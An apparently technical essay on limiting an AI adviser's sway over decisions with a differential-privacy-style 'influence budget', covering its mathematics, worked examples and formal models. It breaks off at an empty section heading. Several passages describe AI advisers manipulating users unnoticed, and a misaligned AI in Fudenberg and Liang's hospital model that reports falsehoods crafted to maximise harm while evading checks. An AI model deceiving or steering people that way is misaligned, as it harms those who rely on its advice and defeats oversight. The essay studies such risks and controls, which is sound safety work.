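# Helpfulness and limited influence: can a privacy-style budget leave an AI adviser useful?

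## What does a privacy budget limit, and what would an influence budget limit?

An influence budget is a cap on how far an AI adviser can change the decisions of the people it advises. Here, an adviser is a system that affects the world only through what it tells a user, the person or institution that makes the decision. The cap is modeled on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much one person's data can change a published statistic. Statisticians achieve that guarantee by adding noise, which deliberately makes the published number slightly wrong. It is much less clear that an adviser could make its advice less accurate in the same way and still be worth consulting, since advice helps only by changing what somebody does. No single paper appears to make the whole comparison, though most of its parts have been published.

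### How differential privacy works

Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain disease. Leaving out their names does not protect them for long. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, a book-length introduction to the field, Dwork and Roth (2014) describe a simple attack. An attacker asks how many people in a database have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it, and subtracts. The difference shows whether Mr X has the trait, even if both counts cover thousands of people.

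Differential privacy blocks the attack by making the answer partly random. Take two databases, x and y, that are identical except for one person's record, and let M be the procedure that turns a database into a published output. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) ∈ S].

The pair can go in either order, so one person's record can raise or lower the probability of any output by at most the factor e^ε. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. *We Need a Standard* (2025), a study of what experts would put on a privacy label, describes it as the allowable privacy loss. A smaller ε means more privacy and a less useful answer. *Small Count Privacy and Large Count Utility in Data Publishing* (2012) lists some commonly suggested values: 0.01, 0.1, ln 2 and ln 3, which allow factors of about 1.01, 1.105, 2 and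 3. A factor of 3 can turn even odds into at most three to one. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* illustrates this with an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a person is in the data and can end up at most 75% sure. At ε = 0.1, the same attacker can end up at most 52.5% sure.

A private procedure needs some randomness if its answers depend on the data. If a procedure without randomness gives different answers for two databases, then changing one database into the other a row at a time must change the answer at some step. Anyone who knows every row except the one changed at that step can use the answer to tell that row's old value from its new one.

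The amount of randomness needed depends on sensitivity, the most that one person's record can change the statistic, which is 1 for a count. Dwork and Roth show that for a count, adding a random number from the Laplace distribution (a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero) of scale 1/ε is enough. With ε = 0.1, the scale is 10, and the probability of publishing a number close to z is proportional to e^(−|z − true count|/10). Moving the true count by 1 changes that exponent by at most 0.1, so the probability changes by at most a factor of e^0.1, as the definition requires.

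If the hospital has 10,000 patients and 1,000 of them have the disease, the noise puts the published count off by 10 on average, or 1%, and by more than 30 only about one time in twenty. A health planner will make the same plans whether the count reads 988 or 1,017. Adding the same noise to a single patient's yes or no, coded as 1 or 0, almost completely hides the answer, as intended. The output might be 7.3 or −12.6. A reader's best strategy is to guess "yes" if the number is above one half and "no" otherwise, which is right 52.4% of the time for a patient equally likely to be sick or well.

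The trade-off between privacy and accuracy improves as a database grows, because the noise added to a count does not grow with it. Dwork and Roth give the example of first names in the 2010 American census, in a country of 300 million people. At ε = 1, one could publish the frequency of 10,000 names at once and, with 95% probability, every count would be within about 12 people of the true number.

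### From records to messages

The argument for applying this limit to an adviser assumes that the user cannot check the adviser's goals. Oberman (2026) argues in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* that a system that can only talk is not necessarily safe, because although users can ignore any single piece of advice, over months they stop second-guessing an adviser that is usually right. They may not notice the influence, either. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that when an AI agent advocates for a particular outcome, tailoring it to the user can alter decisions without a matching change in how users rate the agent. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) distinguishes beneficial persuasion from harmful manipulation, which is sound in principle, but a user in mid-conversation may be unable to tell them apart. A cap on influence does not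 require anyone to do so, and it keeps the damage through any one decision within the budget however bad the adviser's goals are. Oberman also notes a drawback, which is that the cap limits helpful influence as well as harmful influence.

Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) argue in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* that differential privacy is best understood as a limit on cause and effect. They generalise it from databases to any two variables X and Y, so that setting X to a different value can change the probability of any value of Y by at most a factor of e^ε. They think researchers who apply differential privacy outside privacy are "really trying to limit effect sizes". If X is the adviser's message and Y is the user's decision, this limit is an influence budget.

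| Differential privacy | Influence budget |
|---|---|
| One person's data record | One message from the adviser, silence included |
| The published output | The user's decision |
| Privacy budget ε: changing one record changes the probability of any output by at most e^ε | Influence budget ε: changing the message changes the probability of any decision by at most e^ε |
| The recipient wants a fact about many records | The recipient wants the effect of the message |

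An adviser stays within an influence budget of ε if, for any two messages and any decision, the user is at most e^ε times as likely to make that decision after one message as after the other. If a patient is evenly torn between surgery and waiting, and ε is 0.1, no message can raise the chance of surgery above 54.8%, and the chances after any two messages can differ by at most five percentage points.

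The causal reading matters more for advice than for databases. A restaurant app that predicts its customer perfectly will recommend the fish whenever the customer was going to order it anyway. The recommendation and the order then always match, but the app has no influence. Influence depends on how the order would change if someone set the recommendation from outside, for instance by a coin toss. Tschantz and colleagues' definition also takes the worst case over background circumstances, so a cap that held for the average user but failed for a credulous one would not qualify.

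Other researchers have used differential privacy for purposes besides privacy. *More Than Privacy* (2020), a survey, covers its use against overfitting, where a learning program fits the accidents of its data. *Differential Advising in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies Laplace noise to advice that one learning program gives another, but the aim is to make advice from similar situations usable, not to restrain the adviser. Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* (2026) is closer to an influence budget, because it calls for explicit limits on how much an AI system can shift a person's preferences and beliefs over time. Preferences are harder to observe than decisions, and a person can make a very bad decision without any change in preferences, so a cap on these shifts would limit different effects from a cap on influence over decisions.

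Any measure of influence needs a baseline, meaning what the user would have decided without the advice. In *The Value of AI Advice* (2024), a formal model of advice to experts, the expert judges the case first, and that judgement becomes the final decision if the AI offers nothing. This works when the expert has already formed a view, but less well when the adviser usually warns of danger, because the user will take its silence for an all-clear. (Dwork and Roth similarly observe that a database's refusal to answer can itself reveal information.) Silence therefore counts as one of the messages under the cap, and the baseline is best recorded before the adviser has a chance to speak. *Annie, Are You Okay?* also recommends measuring influence from an initial judgement, rather than asking people how much they trust the system. It cites earlier work in which the models that users rated most persuasive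 changed users' opinions least.

Total variation distance is another, simpler measure of the distance from the baseline. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap. If a user would pick option A 70% of the time alone and 50% of the time after a message, the distance is 0.2. At a given ε, it cannot exceed (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which gives the five-point limit in the surgery example.

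A small total variation distance does not guarantee a small ratio, especially for rare decisions. Suppose a message raises the chance that a user empties a pension fund from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The total variation distance is only 0.009, but the ratio is 10, so the message needs an influence budget of ln 10, about 2.3. Someone worried about rare catastrophes would therefore prefer to limit the ratio. But under any finite budget, no message may bring about a decision that the user had no chance of reaching alone, because e^ε times zero is zero. Dwork and Roth's looser version of the definition adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side, which would leave a little room for new ideas. When ε is zero, δ is a cap on total variation distance.

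### Where the cap would sit

Further computation on a differentially private output cannot weaken the privacy guarantee. Dwork and Roth call this immunity to post-processing. To prove it, let f be a deterministic computation on the output, let S be any set of results, and let T be the set of outputs that f maps into S. The result is in S exactly when the output is in T, and the original guarantee already covers T. If f uses its own randomness, it is a mixture of deterministic computations, and the guarantee also holds for the mixture.

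An adviser's influence runs from the draft (what the adviser would say without restriction) to the message the user receives, and then to the user's decision. Suppose an outside mechanism adds enough randomness between draft and message that changing the draft changes the probability of any message by a factor of at most e^ε. Changing the draft then changes the probability of any decision by at most the same factor. Like the analyst in the privacy case, the user cannot weaken this bound, whether they are gullible, contrary, panicking or feeding the message into a second AI system. Tschantz and colleagues prove the causal version, in which the bound extends to every later consequence.

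The cap works only if the draft reaches the user solely through the capped message, a condition that would be easy to break in practice. Tone, length, timing and the choice of examples all count as part of the message, so a mechanism that randomised the "yes" or "no" but left the explanatory paragraph unchanged would not limit the draft's influence. The cap also randomises the advice as much for a careful user as for a careless one.

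The alternative is to apply the cap to the user's decisions rather than to the messages, which is strictly what the influence budget describes. Enforcing that cap requires a model of how the user turns messages into decisions. Oberman uses a very simple one. With probability λ, the influence share (which Oberman writes as ε), the user does what the message directs, and otherwise the user does what they would have done anyway. *The Value of AI Advice* similarly weights each possible piece of advice by an estimate of how likely the expert is to accept it.

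The amount of influence budget an adviser uses depends heavily on how the user is modelled. Suppose λ is 0.05, so that the user follows the advice one time in twenty. If the user is evenly split between two options, advice for the first raises its chance to 52.5% and advice against it lowers the chance to 47.5%. The ratio is 1.105, which uses an influence budget of 0.1. If the user would otherwise choose the first option only one time in a hundred, the same advice raises its chance to about 6% or lowers it to just under 1%. The ratio is then more than 6 and the budget used is about 1.8, although the user is no more likely to follow the advice. An enforcer who had the right λ but wrongly assumed an even split would underestimate the budget used by a factor of about eighteen.

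λ also misses some kinds of influence. In Oberman's example, a driver hears the recommended turn, infers that there must be traffic ahead, and takes a third route that nobody suggested. This is arguably the best kind of influence, but the model doesn't account for it. A cap on decisions is only as reliable as the enforcer's understanding of how people respond to advice. A cap on messages doesn't require that understanding, but it makes the advice itself worse.

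Under either kind of budget, the ε values of repeated uses add up, so ten messages at ε = 0.1 can together move a decision as far as one message at ε = 1. *What is a privacy budget?* compares the total budget to a dollar, which can be spent on a single one-dollar question, or on one 30-cent question and seven 10-cent questions.

### Who wants the effect

The definitions carry over from records to messages with little change, but the purpose does not. A privacy analyst needs only a fact about many people, and has to hide a different fact, about one person. In Dwork and Roth's example, a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who reads it may raise a smoker's premium, but would have done so whether or not that smoker took part, because his record hardly affected the result.

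Differential privacy weakens in proportion to the number of records that change, so for k people the permitted factor is e^(kε). Dwork and Roth count this as a virtue, because replacing a whole survey of cancer patients with healthy teenagers ought to change the answers. In the hospital example, with ε = 0.1, one patient can make any published output at most 10.5% more likely. The 1,000 sick patients together can make it more likely by a factor of up to e^100, which is practically no limit. A useful statistic can therefore depend heavily on the group but only slightly on any one patient. Advice on a single decision can't, because it resembles a database with one row, and that row is what the user asked to see.

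Dwork and Roth describe a related problem when they compare privacy with encryption. Encryption can treat the receiver, who should read the message, differently from the eavesdropper, who should not. In data analysis, the analyst who receives the statistics is also the snoop who might misuse them, so withholding everything from the snoop leaves the analyst with nothing. Differential privacy avoids this problem because the analyst's question and the snoop's question have different answers. With an adviser, the user is both the person to inform and the person to protect, and both aims depend on the same quantity, how far the message moves the decision. The patient torn between surgery and waiting wanted the adviser's help in choosing, but a budget of 0.1 leaves the patient almost evenly divided.

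## Must useful advice change decisions a lot?

The case of the torn patient generalises into an argument that a tightly capped adviser is useless:

1. Advice improves a user's results only by changing what the user decides.
2. A small change in the probabilities of a user's decisions can improve the expected result by only a small fraction of what is at stake, meaning the gap between the best and the worst payoff.
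3. A small influence budget allows only a small change in those probabilities.
4. Therefore an adviser on a small influence budget can improve the expected result by only a small fraction of what is at stake.

The two claims about probabilities are theorems with short proofs. The claim that advice helps only by influencing decisions is an assumption about what advice is for, so it is easier to dispute. The argument also doesn't show that advice with limited influence is useless, since a small fraction of a large stake can be a lot of money.

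### What information is worth

The assumption has a long history in decision analysis, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. Ronald Howard made it precise in *Information Value Theory* (1966), reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). Howard defines the value of a piece of information as the expected profit from choosing with it minus the expected profit from choosing without it. Information that would leave every choice unchanged is worth nothing by this measure.

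In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The company's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 (in millions of dollars, say), and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. Without help, the company does best to bid 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96, or about 0.28. A clairvoyant who revealed the lowest rival bid would double that, because the company could bid just below it when it was above the company's expected cost and stay out otherwise. A clairvoyant who revealed the company's own cost would add only 1/96. Revealing both would add 29/96, slightly more than the two gains combined, because the company could then avoid every loss. These gains are upper limits on what a real adviser on the same questions could be worth.

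When the company learns its own cost, it almost always changes its bid from 1.25 to another figure between 1 and 1.5. The total variation distance between its bids with and without the information is therefore 1, the largest possible. Its expected profit rises by less than 4%, so a large change in decisions can bring very little benefit. The uselessness argument depends on a different claim, that a large benefit requires a large change.

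### The most that a small change can gain

Take a single case, with its facts fixed. Let P(a) be the probability that the user chooses option a without advice, let Q(a) be the probability with advice, and let u(a) be the payoff from a. Then

expected gain = Σ u(a) · [Q(a) − P(a)] ≤ (highest payoff − lowest payoff) × TV(P, Q),

where TV is the total variation distance. The inequality is a standard one, and *Partially ordered models* (2010), a paper in probability theory, has a short proof. Divide the options into those that the advice makes more likely and all the others. Probabilities add up to 1, so whatever the favoured options gain, the others lose, and that amount is the total variation distance. The advice has in effect moved this much probability from one group to the other. It would gain the most if all of the probability came from the worst option and went to the best one, which gives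 the right-hand side. With only two options the probability has nowhere else to go, so advice that favours the better option reaches the limit. *Deep Inventory Management* (2022) proves the same inequality by rescaling the payoffs to run from 0 to 1.

When the facts vary, the inequality holds in each case and therefore on average, but the comparison has to be made case by case. Suppose that surgery is right for half of all patients, and that patients without advice choose it at random half the time. A perfect adviser would correct half of all the decisions, but half of the patients would still have surgery, so an auditor who looked only at the overall rate would find no influence. The influence budget avoids this mistake because it compares what the same user would do after different messages.

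The last step is to derive the limit on the distance from the budget. For any set of decisions, let p be its probability after one message and q its probability after another. The budget requires q ≤ e^ε · p. It also applies to the decisions outside the set, so 1 − p ≤ e^ε · (1 − q). The gap q − p is widest when both conditions hold with equality, which happens at p = 1/(1 + e^ε) and q = e^ε/(1 + e^ε). Subtracting gives the ceiling stated earlier, (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which equals tanh(ε/2). This is about 5% at ε = 0.1, 46% at ε = 1 and 91% at ε = 3.

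*Picture the Epsilon* (2026), a paper on image privacy, derives the same formula from how well an observer who sees only the output can guess the input. Under differential privacy, the false-alarm and miss rates of any such test add up to at least 2/(1 + e^ε). In the case of advice, the observer sees what the patient decided and guesses whether the adviser recommended surgery or waiting. At ε = 0.1, the two error rates add up to at least 0.95, compared with 1 for blind guessing.

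The budgets of repeated messages add up, so the ceiling rises with each one. *Minimax optimal differentially private synthetic data for smooth queries* (2026) gives the matching formula, tanh(εh/2), for databases that differ in h records. Ten messages about the same decision, each with a budget of 0.1, raise the ceiling to 46%, and thirty raise it to 91%. An adviser with a small budget for each message could therefore be both useful and dangerous over a long conversation.

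A similar bound would apply to limits on changes in belief. *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (2020) proves that when a decision-maker's beliefs change, the lowest achievable expected loss changes by at most the range of losses times the total variation distance between the old and new beliefs. A small change in belief can still reverse a decision. Someone who thinks option A has a 49% chance of being right will pick B, and at 51% will pick A. But under the new beliefs, A is only two percentage points more likely to be right than B, so switching is worth only 2% of the stake.

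### A $10,000 choice

Suppose a shopkeeper must choose between two leases, one of which has a hidden repair bill of $10,000. Each lease is equally likely to be the bad one. The shopkeeper cannot tell them apart, so he picks the right one half the time and his expected loss is $5,000. If he always follows an adviser that is right 99% of the time, his expected loss falls to $100, so the advice is worth $4,900.

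With an influence budget of 0.1, the chance of taking lease A may differ by at most five percentage points between the messages "take A" and "take B". The best arrangement is a 52.5% chance of taking A after "take A" and a 47.5% chance after "take B", so even an adviser that is never wrong can raise the chance of the right choice only to 52.5%. This improvement is worth about $250, or 5% of the adviser's value without a cap.

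The general inequality would allow $500, which is 5% of $10,000. The adviser achieves only half of this because the shopkeeper starts midway between the two messages, and each can move the choice by only 2.5 points. An adviser could instead use all of its allowed influence in one direction, raising the chance of lease A to 54.8%, as with the surgery patient, but then no message could bring that chance below 50%. The shopkeeper would make the right choice 52.4% of the time on average, slightly less often than before.

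| Influence budget ε | Largest gap between two messages | Right choice, at most | Value of the advice, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 points | 52.5% | $250 |
| 1 | 46 points | 73.1% | $2,310 |
| 3 | 91 points | 95.3% | $4,530 |
| 4.6 | 98 points | 99% | $4,900 |

A budget of 4.6 doesn't restrain the 99% reliable adviser. It would also allow a malicious adviser to steer the shopkeeper to the bad lease 99% of the time, which would add $4,900 to the expected loss. The table covers only two options, and the ceiling on reliability is lower with more options.

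A cap of 0.1 would probably limit much of the advice people already take. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) in which people reported following an AI system's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations, though these self-reports may overstate how much they changed. It also cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026), in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. Users can therefore filter out some bad advice on their own, whereas a cap reduces the effect of both good and bad reasons.

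### Surprising advice costs the most

Suppose that instead of starting with no opinion, the shopkeeper is 99% likely to take lease A, the bad one. A budget of 0.1 lets the adviser raise the chance of lease B from 1% to about 1.1%, which is worth about $10. Without a cap, an adviser that raised that chance to 99% would be worth $9,800. A cap on ratios therefore limits advice most for users who are confidently wrong, who are also the users advice could help most.

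Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, derives a related threshold for the recommendations of AI systems. Park's concern is that an organisation which buys a commercial model also takes on the values that the vendor trained into it, and may be unable to change the model's recommendations when it has good reason to. Park represents this rigidity as a limit on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's default recommendations and the ones it gives under other instructions. For default probabilities p₀ and new probabilities p, the divergence is

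D(p ‖ p₀) = Σ p(a) · ln[p(a)/p₀(a)].

KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of new to old probabilities, weighted by the new probabilities. It is zero when nothing has changed, and its unit is the nat when natural logarithms are used. To overturn a default, the model must at least bring the default's probability down to even odds. That takes about 0.51 nats if the default starts at 0.90, 1.61 if it starts at 0.99, and 2.76 if it starts at 0.999.

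An influence budget limits the largest of these logarithms rather than their average, so overturning a default takes an even larger budget. The right-hand column below shows the budget needed to move a user from the same starting points to even odds.

| Starting chance of the favoured option | KL divergence needed (Park) | Influence budget ε needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.51 nats | 1.61 |
| 0.99 | 1.61 nats | 3.91 |
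| 0.999 | 2.76 nats | 6.21 |

Park tested how easily models change their recommendations, using 20 business dilemmas. In one, tests at a food factory show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and the model must recommend either halting production or continuing while monitoring. Park collected 50 answers to each dilemma in neutral terms, and 50 more under each of three kinds of pressure, such as a warning that the company was close to bankruptcy. Park then checked whether pressure overturned the model's default recommendation when that default fitted the vendor's values, as halting production does here. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, pressure overturned the default in 20 of 30 cases before the training that instils those values, and in 5 of 57 afterwards. It did so in 15 of 60 cases for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and 1 of 60 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

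In the trained Llama model, defaults with higher thresholds were harder to overturn. At least one kind of pressure overturned the default in two of the four dilemmas with thresholds below 0.3 nats, and in none of the nine with thresholds above 1. The groups are tiny, and almost any theory would predict that firm defaults are harder to change than weak ones, so the results are at most a modest confirmation of the formula.

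Applying this threshold to a user's decisions is an analogy. The same arithmetic works, because KL divergence is defined for any set of probabilities, but the limit in Park's model comes from a vendor's training, and people may have no similar limit. A driver who is 99% likely to take the usual bridge will easily change route on hearing that it has collapsed. If the driver then avoids the bridge 99 times in 100, that change requires an influence budget of at least 4.6, so a cap of 0.1 would rule out a warning that might save the driver's life.

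Park also observes that flexibility and safety draw on the same budget, since a limit tight enough to prevent harmful recommendations also removes legitimate ones. Likewise, a cap loose enough to let an honest adviser turn the driver back from a collapsed bridge would also let a dishonest one turn the driver back from a sound bridge.

### Large stakes, reassurance and the choice of baseline

The inequality limits a fraction of the stake, so the dollar amount grows with the stake. If the bad lease cost $10 million, the same 2.5 points would be worth $250,000, which would pay for a great deal of advice. So "useless" is too strong a general description of a tightly capped adviser. But higher stakes increase the possible harm by the same factor, and an adviser with bad goals could use the same 2.5 points to cost the shopkeeper $250,000.

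The budget doesn't depend on the stakes. Howard made a similar complaint about Claude Shannon's theory of information, which measures information by probabilities alone. If losing one's savings on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either contains the same amount of information by Shannon's measure. A budget of 0.1 likewise sets the same limit for a choice of supper as for a choice of investments, so whoever sets the budget has to consider the consequences separately.

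Advice can also be valuable without changing any decision, which challenges the argument more directly. A traveller about to leave for the station may be glad to hear that the train is running, because it saves worry and a second look at the timetable. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) suggests that people can like advice that has no effect on what they do. Participants had a chance to win £97 and decided how much of it to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. They preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither kind of advice changed their behaviour when real money was involved. However, preferring an adviser is weak evidence of having benefited from it, and the average donation can stay the same while some people give more and others less.

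Reassurance also depends on what the adviser would have said if the news had been bad. If the cap works by randomising messages, with a budget of 0.1, the traveller would be almost as likely to hear "the train is running" on a day when it was cancelled, so the message is no reason to stop worrying. If the cap applies to the traveller's decisions and leaves the messages accurate, the relief is justified. But on a day when the message was "cancelled", the traveller would have to set off for the station almost as often as if there had been no message. Reassurance is therefore a counterexample to the uselessness argument only under a cap on decisions, and that cap leaves the user barely able to act on bad news.

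The size of the change also depends on the baseline. Suppose that without the adviser, the shopkeeper would have hired a surveyor and picked the right lease 95% of the time. The 99% reliable adviser then improves the choice by four points, worth $400 plus the surveyor's fee, where it improved a random choice by 49 points. The advice and the final decision are the same in both cases. (One could even use another adviser's recommendation as the baseline.)

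The shopkeeper's four-point improvement does not fit within a small budget, because cutting the chance of a mistake from 5% to 1% is a factor of five and needs a budget of at least 1.6. With a budget of 0.1, the chance of a mistake could fall only to about 4.5%, worth $48. *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023) adds a separate limit, a cap on total variation distance, to the usual privacy guarantee. If that cap were the only limit on the adviser, setting it at five points would permit the whole improvement. The uselessness argument is therefore much weaker against a cap on distance, at least for users who are already right most of the time. As in the pension example, though, such a cap gives little protection against rare disasters.

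### When advice stops a search

Accurate advice can also make decisions worse. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) studies users who can spend time or money to gather more information after hearing from an AI system. In the paper's example, a clinician decides whether to treat a patient. Treatment scores 3 points if the patient's condition is severe (10% of patients), 1 point if it is mild (30%), and −3 points if the patient should not be treated (60%). Leaving a patient untreated scores zero.

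Without the AI system, the clinician runs tests and treats about 23% of patients. The treatment decisions score 0.364 on average, or 0.120 after subtracting the cost of the tests. When the AI system is added, it identifies every severe case without error, and the clinician treats those patients. For the other patients, treatment is twice as likely to harm as to help, and the possible benefit is small, so further tests are no longer worth their cost. The clinician stops testing and leaves these patients untreated.

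The average score of the decisions falls by 17.6%, to 0.300. The losses fall on patients with the mild condition, some of whom the clinician would otherwise have found and treated. The clinician benefits, because the average score after subtracting the cost of tests rises from 0.120 to 0.300. Chen and colleagues judge the advice by the quality of the decisions, arguing that the effort often falls only on the person deciding and is hard for others to observe.

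The harm in this example occurs even though the adviser is honest and the clinician interprets every message correctly and chooses tests sensibly. Chen and colleagues also prove that, in their model, this kind of harm requires at least three possible states of the world. With only two, as in the lease example, accurate advice never lowers the expected quality of the decision, whatever the options and payoffs. In another of their examples, a triage problem with four categories, the advice draws attention to a routine category at the expense of three serious ones, and decision quality falls by only about 0.6%. Both examples are constructed, so they show that the harm is possible but not how common it is.

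The treatment example shows a problem with measuring influence against a first impression. Before any tests, the clinician's best guess is to leave the patient untreated, and hearing that the case is not severe doesn't change that decision. An auditor who compared the two judgements would find no influence on nine patients out of ten. Yet the message stopped tests that would have led the clinician to treat at least 14% of those patients. The initial judgement cannot reveal this, because the clinician would have gone on to learn more. Influence should be measured against the decision the clinician would have reached by continuing alone. By that measure, the advice reduces the chance of treatment from a positive number to zero, which no finite influence budget permits.

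Chen and colleagues also show that whenever advice can do this kind of harm, it can be made steadily more informative in a way that first worsens decisions and then improves them. In the treatment example, one could start with silence and then, on a growing share of occasions, reveal whether the case is severe, which lowers the average score from 0.364 to 0.300. Gradually replacing that message with a full diagnosis then raises the score to 0.6. An engineer who degraded a full diagnosis to fit a budget could therefore end up with an adviser worse than silence, although a small budget would also keep the loss small.

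To detect such effects, Chen and colleagues recommend that audits record follow-up tests, searches and checks as well as final choices. Anyone enforcing an influence budget would need the same records to estimate what the user would have decided alone.

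## What do formal models of restricted advisers show?

People usually have to limit an adviser without knowing whether it is honest, because they would not need to limit one they knew was honest and would not consult one they knew was hostile. Economists and computer scientists have modelled versions of this problem in which the designer cannot change the adviser's goals and can only restrict the means available to it. None of the models below uses an influence budget exactly as defined earlier, but each restricts something close to it.

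### A hospital that cannot vet its adviser

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models a designer, such as a hospital, that must decide which patients should have a risky treatment. The hospital scores 1 for treating a patient who needs it, −1 for treating one who doesn't, and 0 for leaving a patient untreated. It knows from past records what share of patients need the treatment, but not which ones. It can give an AI system one more attribute of each patient, such as the timing of irregular heartbeats. The AI system then reports what share of patients need treatment in each group defined by that attribute, and the hospital treats every group in which the reported share is at least half.

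The AI system knows the truth and is either aligned, in which case it reports the truth, or misaligned, in which case it reports whatever will do the most harm. The misaligned type's report still has to agree with the overall share of patients in need and the size of each group, because the hospital knows both and would notice a mismatch.

Each choice of attribute therefore has two scores, one for the best case and one for the worst. In the best case, the AI system is aligned and the attribute turns out to be as useful as the records allow. In the worst case, the system is misaligned and the facts are the least favourable. A choice is on the frontier if no other choice raises one score without lowering the other.

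Suppose that 2,500 out of 10,000 patients need the treatment. Without the AI system, the hospital treats nobody, because a patient picked at random is more likely to suffer than to benefit, and it scores zero. Now the hospital reveals to the AI system an attribute that separates 100 patients from the rest. At best, all 100 need the treatment, the AI system says so, and the hospital scores 100. At worst, none of them needs it, the AI system says they all do, and the hospital scores −100. The AI system cannot make the hospital treat the other 9,900, because it would have to report that at least 4,950 of them need treatment, and the hospital knows that only 2,500 patients do. The attribute therefore limits the possible gain and harm to 1% of patients.

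A more revealing attribute moves both scores away from zero by the same amount. If the attribute isolates a share q of the patients, where q is at most 25%, the two scores per patient are −q and q. The frontier is a straight line from (0, 0), where the AI system learns nothing, to (−0.25, 0.25), where an aligned system can pick out exactly the patients who need treatment. This agrees with the inequality in the previous section, under which changing a small share of decisions can gain only a small share of the stake.

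The restriction is closer to a cap on total variation distance than to an influence budget. It lets the AI system change 1% of the hospital's decisions but doesn't limit how much each of those decisions can change. After the report, the hospital treats all 100 of those patients, though it would never have treated any of them without advice, and no finite influence budget allows such a change.

If the frontier is straight, a hospital that maximizes its expected score has little reason to choose partial restriction. Suppose the hospital thinks the AI system is misaligned with probability α and weights the two scores accordingly. Its expected score is (1 − α)q − αq = (1 − 2α)q. This rises with q if α is below one half, so the hospital should reveal as much as it can, and falls with q if α is above one half, so it should reveal nothing. A small q is best only if the hospital has set a limit on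 harm. In one of Fudenberg and Liang's examples, 30% of patients need treatment and the designer will accept mistreating at most 10%, so the attribute should isolate no more than 10%.

The one-for-one exchange between gain and harm depends on the payoffs. If a needless treatment did twice as much harm as a needed one did good, each point of possible gain would come with two points of possible loss. The best case also assumes that the attribute is related to need. If it isn't, an aligned AI system reports this and the hospital gains nothing, while a misaligned one can still claim that all 100 patients in the small group need treatment. About 25 of them would, so the hospital would score −50. A designer who expects most attributes to be useless therefore faces a worse trade-off than the frontier shows.

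### When partial trust beats both extremes

The line is straight because the misaligned AI system can lie effectively about only one of the two groups. To make the hospital treat everybody outside the isolated group, it must report that at least half of them need treatment. If a share p of all patients need treatment, this is possible only when (1 − q)/2 is no more than p, which means q is at least 1 − 2p. The designer never has a reason to isolate more than p. When p is below 1/3, 1 − 2p is larger than p, so no attribute worth revealing lets the AI system do this. When p is above 2/3, the same argument applies in reverse. The hospital treats everybody by default, and the AI system can only pick out a few patients to leave untreated.

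Between 1/3 and 2/3, the AI system has more room to lie. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 patients need treatment, and the hospital reveals an attribute that isolates 4,000 patients. Even if those are exactly the 4,000 in need, a misaligned AI system can report that none of them need treatment and that two thirds of the other 6,000 do. This report agrees with the records, so the hospital treats the other 6,000, none of whom need it.

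The hospital can avoid this by isolating slightly fewer than 2,000 patients, which leaves more than 8,000. A report that half of the remaining patients need treatment would then imply more than 4,000 patients in need, which the hospital knows to be false. Fudenberg and Liang call this choice the hedge point. The table compares it with the alternatives and includes the expected score for a hospital that thinks there is a 40% chance the AI system is misaligned.

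| What the AI system learns | Worst case | Best case | Expected score at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An attribute isolating just under 2,000 patients (hedge point) | −2,000 | 2,000 | 400 |
| Full access or nothing, on a fair coin toss | −3,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| An attribute isolating 4,000 patients (full access) | −6,000 | 4,000 | 0 |

Here the hospital should partly restrict the AI adviser if the chance of misalignment is between one third and one half. Moving from this hedge point to full access adds 2,000 to the best case and takes 4,000 from the worst, so full access is better only if the chance is below one third. Above one half, the hospital should shut the AI system out.

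The coin toss in the table, which chooses at random between trust and distrust, has the same best case as the hedge point but a lower worst case. When only 2,500 patients need treatment, a lottery does no worse on average. Giving full access 4% of the time has expected scores of −100 at worst and 100 at best, the same as the attribute that isolates 100 patients. The lottery would still be a strange way to protect patients, since one time in 25 it exposes 2,500 of them to mistreatment at once, while the attribute never exposes more than 100. Randomising helps a designer who wants something between the hedge point and full access. With 4,000 patients in need, a fair coin toss between those two scores −4,000 at worst and 3,000 at best. An attribute that isolated 3,000 patients would have the same best case but a worst case of −5,000, because the misaligned AI system could make the hospital treat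 the other 7,000.

A hospital with several groups of patients can decide separately for each group whether to hedge. Fudenberg and Liang give an example with two groups, in which 65% and 52% of patients need treatment. At the hedge point, the AI system can affect up to 30% of the patients in the first group but only 4% in the second. Hedging therefore gives up most of the possible benefit in the second group, where the hospital's own guess is little better than a coin toss. By their formula, the hospital should start to hedge in the first group when the chance of misalignment passes about 13%, and in the second only when it passes about 48%.

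The hedge point also depends on which controls the designer has. In the April revision of *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) let the designer fix the share of each group that receives the treatment. The frontier is then one straight line at every level of need, as long as nothing limits how much the attribute might reveal. In the example above, a fixed rate of 40% would stop the misaligned AI system from switching to the larger group, so the worst case would be −4,000. In the June version, they find that a designer who becomes more willing to accept a bad outcome should delegate the most uncertain cases first and the more predictable ones later.

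### Making help larger than harm

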